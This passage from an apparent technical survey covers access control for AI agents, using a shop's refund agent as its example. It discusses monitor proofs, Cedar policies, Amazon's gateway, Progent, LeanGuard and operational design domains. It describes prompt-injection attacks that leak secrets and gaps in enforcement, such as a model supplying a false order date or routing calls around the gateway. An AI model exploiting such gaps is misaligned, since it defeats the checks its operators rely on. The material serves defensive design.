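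It did worse on code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read, and its data included a vulnerability that was still secret. In a longer test with a small open model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all nine were in code review. The proof explains why. It has three premises:

1. The monitor decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. It ignores the content and length of the message.
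2. An active grant permits messages to some destination.
3. An outsider can read what arrives there.

If the monitor permits a harmless message, it will also permit one whose text is replaced with a secret, as long as everything listed in the first premise stays the same, because the monitor receives the same input in both cases. The outsider then reads the secret.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the labels stay the same when the data changes. If the system reliably labels card data, and the grant for emails does not cover that label, then inserting a card number changes the monitor's input, so the monitor can refuse. The proof therefore applies where labels are missing or wrong, or where one label covers both harmless and secret text. Tran-Truong and colleagues' code-review attacks exploited both weaknesses. Keeping labels correct while a model rewrites the data is a separate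 problem.

For the refund agent, the customer's inbox meets the second and third premises. If an order record includes a staff note about suspected fraud, and the whole record is labeled "order data", narrowing the token further will not keep that note out of a permitted email. The drafting agent cannot leak the note this way by itself, because its drafts stay inside the shop, but the agent that sends them can.

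A defence has to make one of the premises false. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every legitimate destination as internal, the leaks disappeared. A monitor that searched messages for the secret also stopped every leak, but it blocked four of five legitimate messages, because those messages were supposed to contain the protected data. A shop could instead let the agent fill in only the amount and date in an email with otherwise fixed text, which leaves little room for a secret.

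All of this assumes the first grant was sensible. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external address to that grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as before.

### Whether a right can ever reach someone

Under attenuation alone, a child never holds more authority than its parent. But most systems also have rules for creating accounts, sharing files and granting new permissions. Their owners may want to know whether some series of these steps could give the drafting agent the right to issue refunds.

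Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a user or program could gain a right it lacked. Their model has an access matrix, whose cells list the rights each user or program has over each object, and commands that change it. A command may check for certain rights, then add or remove rights, or create and destroy users, programs and files. A matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. Before testing for safety, an owner would remove trusted parties from the matrix, since they could hand over the right but presumably won't.

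The proof shows that a system of permissions can simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape by a program in the matrix, and the symbol on it by a right that the program holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's current state and position, and "own" rights link each square to the next. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new program whenever the machine needs more tape. The right for the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for all Turing machines whether they reach their final state, so none can decide safety for all systems of permissions.

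Harrison and colleagues stress that one can still analyse a particular system. The question becomes decidable if commands cannot create anything, though answering it probably still takes exponential time in the worst case. It is also decidable if each command makes only one change, but then a program cannot create a file and become its owner in a single step.

More useful restrictions exist. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. In their take-grant model, rights spread only along links that let one party take rights from another or grant rights to it, so an analyst can follow the links. AGENTCAP's delegation rule is simpler. A drafting agent can get a refund token only from an agent that already has one or from the policy engine,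 so the analyst still has to examine the engine's own rules.

### Standards in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main standard for connecting agents to tools. Its developer kits had more than 400 million downloads a month when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version. Its access rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), are optional. They build on OAuth, a family of standards that lets users give a program limited access without sharing their password. The program requests a token for one named tool server, with scopes such as `files:read` that limit what it can do there. That server must not accept or pass on tokens issued for any other server, so a token for the email server won't work at the payment server. For tools running on the same machine, the program instead gets its credentials from its environment.

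If a token lacks a needed scope, the server should reply with the scopes required, and a program acting for a user should try to get a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. Permissions can therefore grow during a task, which is the opposite of attenuation, and the user's consent is often the only check on that growth. NIST warns that people who receive too many consent requests start to approve them without thinking.

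Dantuluri and Sundi point out that MCP also has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. They cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication, which means many operators have not adopted even MCP's optional rules.

Other OAuth standards cover parts of the problem. Token Exchange (2020) can record who acts for whom, and DPoP (2023) ties a token to a key so that a thief who has only the token cannot use it. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP relies, is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, are meant to carry the context of a request along a chain of calls and help narrow authority along the way. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines narrowing authority at each step, a tie to the receiving program, short lifetimes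 and a check outside the model. For now, a shop would have to combine these itself.

NIST is still deciding what to contribute. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, a NIST centre, summarises these comments and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The page still lists the project's scope, and whether to build a demonstration, as open questions.

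## Policy languages and rules checked at each call

Tokens and object references limit what their holders can request. Rule 3 of the refund example instead applies to every refund during an outage, whichever agent requests it and whatever token that agent has. A policy language lets developers keep such rules in one place, and a program checks them before each action. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language of the same name from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

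### Roles and attributes

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles and then assigns people or programs to the roles. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do list application called TinyTodo, members of the "admin" team may do anything and interns may not create lists. When an intern becomes an administrator, only their role has to change. But roles are too coarse for the refund agent, because its role either includes the refund tool or doesn't, whatever the amount. The shop could add a role for refunds up to €50 and move the agent into it during outages, but it would soon need a role for every combination of conditions.

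Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request based on attributes of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. In TinyTodo, users may do anything to a list whose `owner` attribute names them, so one rule covers all current and future lists. A refund's amount and the status of the fraud check can also be attributes. Most practical policies combine attribute-based with role-based access control, and Cedar supports both.

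### Deciding and enforcing

A policy decision point receives a description of a request and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy enforcement point intercepts the action, requests that decision, and then carries out or refuses the action. Cedar's engine is only a decision point. The enforcement point for the refund agent is the harness, or a gateway between the harness and the tools.

This split lets one engine serve many tools, but both the engine and the harness belong to the trusted computing base. Even a correct engine can't enforce the policy if the harness has another route to the payment service, and it can return the wrong decision if the harness passes it the wrong amount.

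### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which is a record of other facts about the request. The engine can also look up stored attributes and group memberships. Each rule states its effect (`permit` or `forbid`), then its scope (the principals, actions and resources it covers), then any conditions. A request satisfies a rule if it falls within the scope, all the `when` conditions are true and all the `unless` conditions are false.

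Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining the results:

1. If the request satisfies any `forbid` rule, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies at least one `permit` rule, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

The order of Cedar's rules makes no difference, because evaluating a rule has no side effects and the decision depends only on which rules the request satisfies. In many firewalls, by contrast, the first matching rule determines the outcome, so anyone who adds a rule has to know which rules come before it. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, to prove that Cedar denies requests by default and that `forbid` overrides `permit`. While working on the proofs, they also found several bugs in Cedar's design.

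Rules 1 and 3 look like this in Cedar, with amounts in whole euros:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"refund_agents",
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
);

// Rule 1: above €200, a second employee must approve
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
)
when { context.amount > 200 }
unless { context has approver &&
         context.approver != context.worker };

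// Rule 3: while the fraud check is down, at most €50
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
)
when { context.amount > 50 && !context.fraud_check_up };
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The harness adds the worker's name from the login, the approver's name from a separate approval screen, and the state of the fraud check. Suppose the agent makes three requests while working for Ines:

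| Request | `permit` rule | Rule 1 | Rule 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €350, no approver, fraud check up | satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied | Deny |
| €350, approved by Omar, fraud check up | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied | Allow |
| €120, no approver, fraud check down | satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied | Deny |

Rule 1 prohibits the €350 request without an approver because the rule's `when` condition is true and its `unless` condition is false. Omar's approval makes the `unless` condition true. Approval by Ines would not, because she is also the worker. The €120 request is too small for Rule 1, but it exceeds the limit for outages.

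Omar's approval only lifts the prohibition in Rule 1, because an `unless` clause in a `forbid` rule never grants permission (AWS, *Understanding Cedar policies*). An approved €350 refund would therefore still fail during an outage, whether or not the shop intended that.

### When a fact is missing

Suppose the harness requests the fraud-check service's status, gets no reply, and leaves `fraud_check_up` out of the context. Rule 3, which is meant for outages, then produces an error when Cedar evaluates it for a €120 refund. Cedar skips rules that produce errors, so only the `permit` rule is satisfied and the refund goes through despite the outage.

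Cedar's designers decided against denying every request that causes an error, because an application with 100 working rules might refuse everything after someone added a faulty 101st. But the engine reports errors along with its decision, so the harness can refuse the refund whenever it finds an error. The shop can also declare in a schema which facts every request must contain. Cedar's validator then checks the rules against the schema, but its guarantee holds only for requests that fit the schema, so the harness has to check the requests too.

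Another option is to move the condition into the `permit` rule, as `when { context.amount <= 50 || context.fraud_check_up }`. An error then removes the permission instead of the prohibition, and the result is Deny. But anyone who later adds a broader `permit` rule will accidentally undo the restriction, which a `forbid` rule would have prevented.

### Rego and the price of expressiveness

Rego is a popular policy language that builds on Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database of known ones. It can search and combine data in ways that Cedar can't. For example, a Rego rule could add up a list of the day's refunds and compare the total with the €1,000 in Rule 4. Cedar can't sum a list, so the harness would have to calculate the total and put it in the context.

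In return, Cedar's rules are faster to evaluate and easier to analyse. In tests on three example applications, Cutler and colleagues found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Most of them worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, but the gap is large. They also translate Cedar rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can determine whether two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests, and if they don't, it produces a request on which they differ. This method always reaches an answer, misses no difference and raises no false alarms. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorisation language had a translation with these properties. Someone who rewrites a Rego policy can test it on many examples, but has no comparable general method for proving that it still allows the same requests.

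Rules 1 and 3 only compare a few values, so the shop would gain little from Rego's extra power.

### One call through Amazon's gateway

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its gateway stands between agents and the tools they reach through MCP, and it can check each tool call against Cedar rules. The checks have been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy Overview* happens to use a refund as its example:

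1. The agent calls the tool `process_refund` for order 12345 and an amount of $450. With the call it sends a login token, which contains the user ID `user-123` and the username `refund-agent`.
2. The gateway turns this into a Cedar request. The principal is the user, the action is the refund tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context contains the tool's arguments. The other facts in the token become tags on the principal.
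3. The policy engine evaluates the rules. In this example a single `permit` rule allows `refund-agent` to issue refunds below $500, so the decision is Allow.
4. The gateway runs the tool and returns the result.

A request for a $600 refund would satisfy no `permit` rule. The gateway would then return an error message instead of a result, and the agent could try something else. An operator can also run the engine in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them, to see what a new rule would block. Such a trial is useful even for simple rules. In *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less" requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

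Rules 1 and 3 would not work here as written. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary rules can use the tool's arguments and the facts in the token, but they cannot add other entries to the context or define new kinds of resource. The gateway's rules therefore cannot refer to the state of the fraud check or the amount a customer paid. To enforce Rule 3, the shop could have a monitoring program add a `forbid` rule for refunds above €50 when the fraud check fails, and remove it afterwards.

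The facts in the token are also more reliable than the tool call's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that a model cannot alter a customer's tier in a signed token but writes the arguments itself. Yet one of the post's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the arguments. A model could get past this rule by supplying a later date, unless the refund tool checked the date against the order.

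The gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If an agent can run shell commands or contact the payment service directly, the rules do not apply to what it does that way, and the gateway will not log it. The shop can configure the payment service to accept requests only from the gateway. Some traffic goes through the gateway unchecked, too. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the rules cover only MCP tools. The gateway always allows agents to read MCP resources, which are data that a tool server publishes. If the shop offered its order records as a resource rather than through a tool, no rule would limit which records an agent could read.

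### AgentSpec: rules that specify a response

Cedar can only return Allow or Deny. An agent's operator may also want to pause the agent, ask a person, or have the agent do something else first. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language whose rules include the response. Each rule has a trigger, which is an event such as an upcoming tool call, one or more conditions to check, and an enforcement action. Their example concerns bank transfers:

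```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before a transfer, AgentSpec runs the function `is_to_family_member`. If the recipient is not a family member, the `user_inspection` action asks the user to confirm. Other enforcement actions stop the agent, run a specified action, or ask a language model to reconsider the step. The last of these offers no firm guarantee, because a model again makes the decision. Rule 1 would need a custom action, because `user_inspection` asks the agent's current user and the shop wants a second employee to confirm.

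Unlike Cedar, AgentSpec allows any action that violates no rule, so the operator has to anticipate each danger. AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, which can test almost anything but are much harder to analyse than Cedar's conditions.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the language in early 2025 on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes code, the rules caught over 90% of risky programs. For a simulated household robot, they stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios based on traffic violations, the vehicle complied with the law every time. These results show that the language can express many kinds of rule, but they provide less evidence about unforeseen dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets.

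### Progent: rules on a tool's arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Cedar. A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as allowing `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is `alice`. Prohibitions take priority and the default is to block. Each rule also has a fallback that can end the run, ask the user, or return an explanation to the agent when a call is blocked.

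A language model normally writes the rules for each task and may revise them along the way. To keep an attacker from exploiting this, an SMT solver compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This applies attenuation to a whole policy. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the operator has chosen. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

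In the main tests, GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of prompt injections succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues made the test harder by approving every expansion automatically. A simpler defence that only chose which tools to offer stopped fewer attacks and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it couldn't set conditions on a tool's arguments and had to allow or block each tool entirely. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

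When Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program that relays the agent's traffic, it does not check calls to tools built into the agent. Amazon's gateway has the same gap. Developers can avoid this by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

### LeanGuard on five Qwen models

A shop's agent may break the rules by mistake as well as because of prompt injection. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) studied such mistakes using 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that gives agents a written policy for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. The researchers turned the parts of these policies that a program can check into 45 rules in Lean 4.

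LeanGuard allows a call if it satisfies at least one permit and every applicable requirement, matches no prohibition, and causes no error during evaluation. A missing fraud-check status would therefore block the refund. Cedar makes the opposite choice about errors. Sankar and colleagues also proved that LeanGuard's decision program agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean.

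They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, under three conditions:

| Condition | Forbidden calls carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | at least 33 | 72.7% |
| Guard, bare denial | 0 | 68.9% |
| Guard, denial with feedback | 0 | 70.9% |

The figure of 33 is a minimum because the researchers could not tell afterwards whether customers had consented to each action. The zeros follow from the design, because LeanGuard carries out only calls that its own rules allow.

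When agents received a bare denial, which told them only that the call did not run, task completion fell by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. When they also received the rule they broke and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, completion fell by 1.8 points, which was not significant. With this feedback, agents also made fewer blocked calls (719 instead of 983) and more often met the missing requirement and then completed the action (48 times instead of 34). Feedback therefore seems worth having, although the difference in task completion between feedback and bare denials could be due to chance. Four models did better with feedback than with bare denials, while the largest did worse, mostly on tasks where it never received a denial.

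Even with feedback, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in the retail tasks, while it rose slightly in the other two domains. Part of the drop may come from a LeanGuard retail rule that was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and blocked 158 calls.

Sankar and colleagues also tried Progent on the same tasks, using the largest Qwen model to write its rules. A forbidden call took effect in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without any guard, but the difference could be due to chance. Completion fell to 66.9%. These findings don't contradict the earlier results, because Progent is mainly meant to stop injected instructions, and most of these violations were an agent's own mistakes, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. But they suggest that rules tailored to a user's request are a poor substitute for the company's rules.

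In a separate test of prompt injections, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, it allowed the agents only to read data, so legitimate tasks that required changes failed, and the completion rate for all legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telephone company's tasks rarely required changes, and there the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of completed tasks. None of the attacks that still succeeded involved a call that changed anything. They did harm through what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false bill amount, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

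### What the current request leaves out

A Cedar decision depends only on the request, the stored data and the rules. If a rule depends on any other fact, another program must record that fact and supply it as an attribute.

Rule 5 shows where the line falls. Its limit on the amount is easy to write as `context.amount > resource.paid` in a `forbid` rule, provided the shop stores the sum paid with each order. But nothing in the request or the order record shows whether the agent has read the order first. For Rule 4, the harness can supply the day's total, and the rule then takes one line:

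```
when { context.refunded_today + context.amount > 1000 }
```

The harness now handles the difficult part, which is determining which refunds count and keeping the total up to date. An auditor cannot see from the Cedar rules how it does this, and Cedar's analysis tools cannot check it.

Rule 2 is harder still. A request to send an email includes the email's text, which Cedar can compare with simple patterns. A pattern might match a card number in its usual format, but not one that the model has spelled out in words. The text alone also does not show which data the model used to write it.

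Of the 33 forbidden calls in the unguarded LeanGuard runs, 17 broke a rule about what had to happen first. LeanGuard can check such rules because it keeps a history of earlier calls. AWS has released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions on past actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on those conditions.

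## Operational design domains

Capabilities, tokens and policies determine what an agent may do, but not how well it performs. A Cedar policy can allow a €120 refund even if nobody has tested the agent on that kind of complaint. Engineers of automated vehicles faced the same problem early, because a car that drives well on a dry motorway may fail in a snowy town. They therefore write down each system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate.

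The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on surroundings, location and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A concept paper from ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle development and testing, gives the examples of a slow shuttle, whose ODD might be fixed routes through a town with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system, whose ODD might be four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

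### Attributes and ranges

To write an ODD, engineers first need a taxonomy, a structured list of attributes that describe a driving situation, such as rainfall, lane width and type of junction. They then state which values of each attribute the system can handle. If X is the set of all possible situations, and Rᵢ contains the permitted values of attribute aᵢ, the ODD is the subset

O = {x ∈ X : a₁(x) ∈ R₁, …, aₙ(x) ∈ Rₙ}

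A situation falls outside as soon as one attribute has a value outside its range. (Separate ranges like these cannot express limits that depend on one another, such as a lower top speed in rain.)

ISO 34503 is the international standard for such descriptions. ISO (2023) still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published one. Its taxonomy has three main branches: scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. The standard is mainly for automation levels 3 and 4, at which a system drives by itself under limited conditions. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits. ISO 34503 does not cover how to monitor the attributes on the road. It grew partly out of a British specification, which BSI has since turned into guidance on applying the ISO standard (*PAS 1883:2025*, 2025).

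ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its standard for exchanging ODDs between programs, in April 2025. Engineers can use it to write an ODD as a spreadsheet or a structured text file and convert between the two.

No taxonomy can list everything that might matter on a road. ASAM's concept paper therefore calls for completeness only relative to the chosen taxonomy, meaning that an ODD places every listed attribute either inside or outside its boundary. A restrictive ODD contains only what is explicitly included, much like a Cedar policy that denies by default, while a permissive ODD contains everything that is not excluded.

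A program can check such a description for mistakes. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the ISO taxonomy as templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. In simplified form, part of the template for a road reads:

```
lane_width: Float(isBetween(2.7, 3.2)) = 2.7
speed_limit: Float(isBetween(0, 30.0))
direction_of_travel: "right_hand_travel" | "left_hand_travel"
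```

The lane width defaults to 2.7 metres. The other two attributes have no default, so the engineer has to fill them in. Skoglund and colleagues' example is an ODD for Sweden with a speed limit of 15 and right-hand travel. Pkl would reject a speed limit of 40 or an attribute that isn't in the template. But these checks apply only to the description, and don't show that the vehicle can drive safely on such a road or that it is on one now.

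### The designed domain and the current conditions

The operational domain (OD) is what the world is actually like. According to ASAM, people often confuse it with the ODD, although the two usually differ. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to the lack of an established term for the OD, for which people invented many substitutes, and gives a mathematical model of the OD. OpenODD can now describe the ODD, the OD and the current operational domain.

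In the notation above, a vehicle is within its ODD at time t if the current situation xₜ belongs to O. When it starts to snow, xₜ changes but O stays the same. Likewise, a motorway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD that covers both, rather than switching between two. A vehicle needs a way to detect that it has left its ODD, and a fallback for when it has, such as stopping safely.

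The permitted context is separate from both. A city may ban automated vehicles from a street they handle well, or allow them on one where nobody has tested them.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development. If many conditions interact, as in aviation, they may not know where the limits lie. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from recorded conditions instead:

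1. Each recorded condition that counts as inside the ODD becomes an anchor. Anchor i gives any condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance, following a bell curve.
2. The total score combines those of all N anchors: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). For example, two anchors with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
3. If some recorded conditions are known to lie outside, the method narrows the most influential bell curves until each of these conditions scores below a set limit.
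4. A condition is inside the ODD if α(x) ≥ ζ. The threshold ζ comes from a separate set of recorded conditions. The method chooses it so that the ODD wrongly excludes at most a given share, such as 10%, of future conditions of the same kind.

Isolated anchors get narrower curves, so the boundary stays close to the data where there are few records.

Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD was already known. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the known ODD. But with a 10% limit on wrongful exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the conditions in the vertical part's ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal part's, because the recorded flights did not cover large areas of either. They also deliberately left one region out of the data. The tightest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted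 55% of points in that region, while the new method accepted 4%, or 0.6% when given examples from the region marked as outside the ODD.

The boundary marks where data are dense, but the system may still be unsafe there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions fall inside the boundary if they appear in the records. If the shop drew the refund agent's boundary around last year's refunds, the boundary would include every kind of refund the agent regularly got wrong.

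### Weighting the situations inside it

A boundary also does not specify how often each situation inside it occurs, and test results depend on those frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. Another, who uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs, measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. If the maker had promised 90%, the second tester would reject the system even though it meets that figure in Germany.

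In Wiesbrock's method, experts still set the boundary. They write an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations, which divides the ODD into classes such as "black dog with a long snout". Each class needs a probability, but a large ODD has too many classes to assign them all by hand. The experts therefore state how common each property is and how some properties depend on others, and an algorithm computes the rest. Testers draw their cases according to these probabilities.

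If an agent fails in at least 1% of cases, the chance that it passes n independent, representative tests in a row is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 such tests without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent is right at least 99% of the time.

The claim is about the average over the whole ODD. It applies to an individual class only if failures are about equally likely throughout that class. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes further until this is probably true, but concedes that hardly anyone can do so systematically in practice.

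### From roads to software

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed ODDs for AI systems in general. In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a hazard is with how severe its consequences are, and both depend on what people use the system for. A biased sentence does little damage in a draft poem, but may do a lot in a report on a job applicant. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risk as a whole, so an assessor has to choose a domain first and assess each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

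This argument is convincing when applied to claims that a model is safe overall, but less so for a few extreme hazards. A model that can give real help with building a weapon is worrying in any product, and an assessor can test for that ability without choosing a domain.

Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories:

- the application, such as law or health;
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
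- the "vector", meaning the parts and interfaces through which harm can arise, such as training data;
- protected characteristics, such as age or religion;
- assets, such as data and money.

Unlike ISO's attributes, most of these have no permitted range that a program could check. Religion, for example, is listed so that assessors consider whether the system might harm members of some religions more than others. The taxonomy therefore helps assessors find hazards, but turning it into a boundary would take further work.

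Three proposals from 2026 are specifically about agents. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope", the space in which a company has certified an agent to operate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks publish a testable claim about each agent. Bensalem and colleagues, whose care robot had to skip a closed room, use three layers. The first checks the plan, the second performs the ODD check, and the third controls the robot's movements.

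| Proposal | What it specifies | Which conditions count as the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal | permitted actions, subject areas, properties that must always hold, regulations, level of autonomy | subject areas, such as sanctions screening |
| Hsu and colleagues | level of autonomy, ODD, permitted and prohibited kinds of action, controls | use case, data, scope, customers, jurisdiction, cost of failure |
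| Bensalem and colleagues | ODD, then level of autonomy, permitted tools and time until the next checkpoint | physical layout, sensors and visibility, time and access, authorisation, social norms |

Tuan and Sanyal's envelope consists largely of permissions and rules. In their example, an agent working as a compliance analyst for a financial firm may report suspicious transactions but not approve loans. The envelope lists the subjects the agent may reason about, but not the kinds of customers or transactions it has been tested on. A separate certificate records the test scenarios and results.

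Hsu and colleagues distinguish the two. In one of their examples, an agent recommends how to resolve alerts about possible money laundering. Its ODD covers retail customers who split up payments to avoid reporting rules or move money unusually fast. It excludes sanctions evasion and other countries, even if the agent's permissions would let it open those cases. The claim lapses after a month, or earlier if the bank materially changes the model, the tools or the controls. It would also be false if tests showed that the agent keeps working after leaving its domain. A platform on which employees build their own agents has an open-ended domain, so Hsu and colleagues consider a single profile for it too broad to be meaningful, a point close to Khlaaf's about general models. They suggest that the platform should instead guarantee upper limits on what any agent built on it can do.

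In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the ODD check gives a yes or no based on an estimate of the current state of the world. A second decision sets how freely the agent may act inside the ODD, for example how fast a robot may move.

Of these proposals, only Tuan and Sanyal's comes with experiments, which tested a way of writing test scenarios, not whether an envelope makes agents safer. A language model wrote scenarios for five combinations of industry and country. Its scenarios covered 48% of 125 legal requirements when it had a structured description of the industry and its regulations, 45% when it had the same information as loose text, 41% with a plain prompt, and 33% when it combined invented user types with categories of scenario. The structured description's advantage over the loose text and the plain prompt could be due to chance. It also didn't help to find more of 25 faults that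 the researchers had planted. Tuan and Sanyal's standard for a certificate is 95% coverage, about twice what they reached. Hsu and colleagues have yet to profile a real deployment, Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their argument with invented figures, and Khlaaf's paper is a position paper.

### An ODD for the refund agent

Suppose the shop tested its refund agent in November and wants to write down what the tests covered. Following Hsu and colleagues' approach, its ODD might look like this:

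| Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Users | signed-in support staff |
| Reason for the refund | goods arrived damaged, late or not at all |
| Language of the complaint | English, German or French |
| Order | one order in euros, with one or several items, no gift cards, no earlier refund |
| Amount | up to €500 |
| Evidence | text only, no photographs |
| Services | order database working; fraud check running or reported as down |
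| Configuration | the model, prompt and tools tested in November |

Ines now receives a complaint in Polish from a customer who wants €120 back for a gift card. The fraud check is running, the day's total is low, the agent has read the order, and the customer paid €120. The refund satisfies all five rules, so it is permitted. But nobody has tested the agent on Polish complaints or gift cards, and it may not check whether the customer has already spent the card. Ines can't learn this from the permission, but she can see from the ODD that she should handle the case herself.

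Conversely, Rule 1 can restrict the agent in cases it handles well. If a customer writes in German about a damaged chair that cost €350, the rule forbids the refund until a second employee approves it, even if the agent resolved every such case correctly in the tests.

The shop can turn parts of the ODD into Cedar rules, for example by having the harness detect the language of a complaint and forbidding refunds if that language is outside the ODD. ODD limits and permissions would then look alike in the policy, but they change for different reasons. A manager can simply decide to raise the €200 limit, but someone has to test the agent in Polish before the shop can add Polish to the ODD. If the shop switches to a new model, its permissions remain valid, but the November tests no longer apply to the agent it is running.

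Tests may also rely on the people around the agent. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent counts as supervised only if the logs show that people actually review its proposals, for instance by taking time over them and sometimes rejecting one. If a reviewer approves every refund within two seconds, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest and would need tests for that higher level of autonomy.

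### Whether software can have an ODD

The main objection to the software proposals is that they copy the form of a vehicle's ODD without the knowledge behind it. Road engineers share categories for junctions, lanes and weather, but the software proposals don't even agree on what kind of thing to list. One lists jurisdictions, another protected characteristics and a third visibility. Hsu and colleagues found 52 possible use cases in finance alone, and they expect to standardise only the format, with each institution writing its own ODDs.

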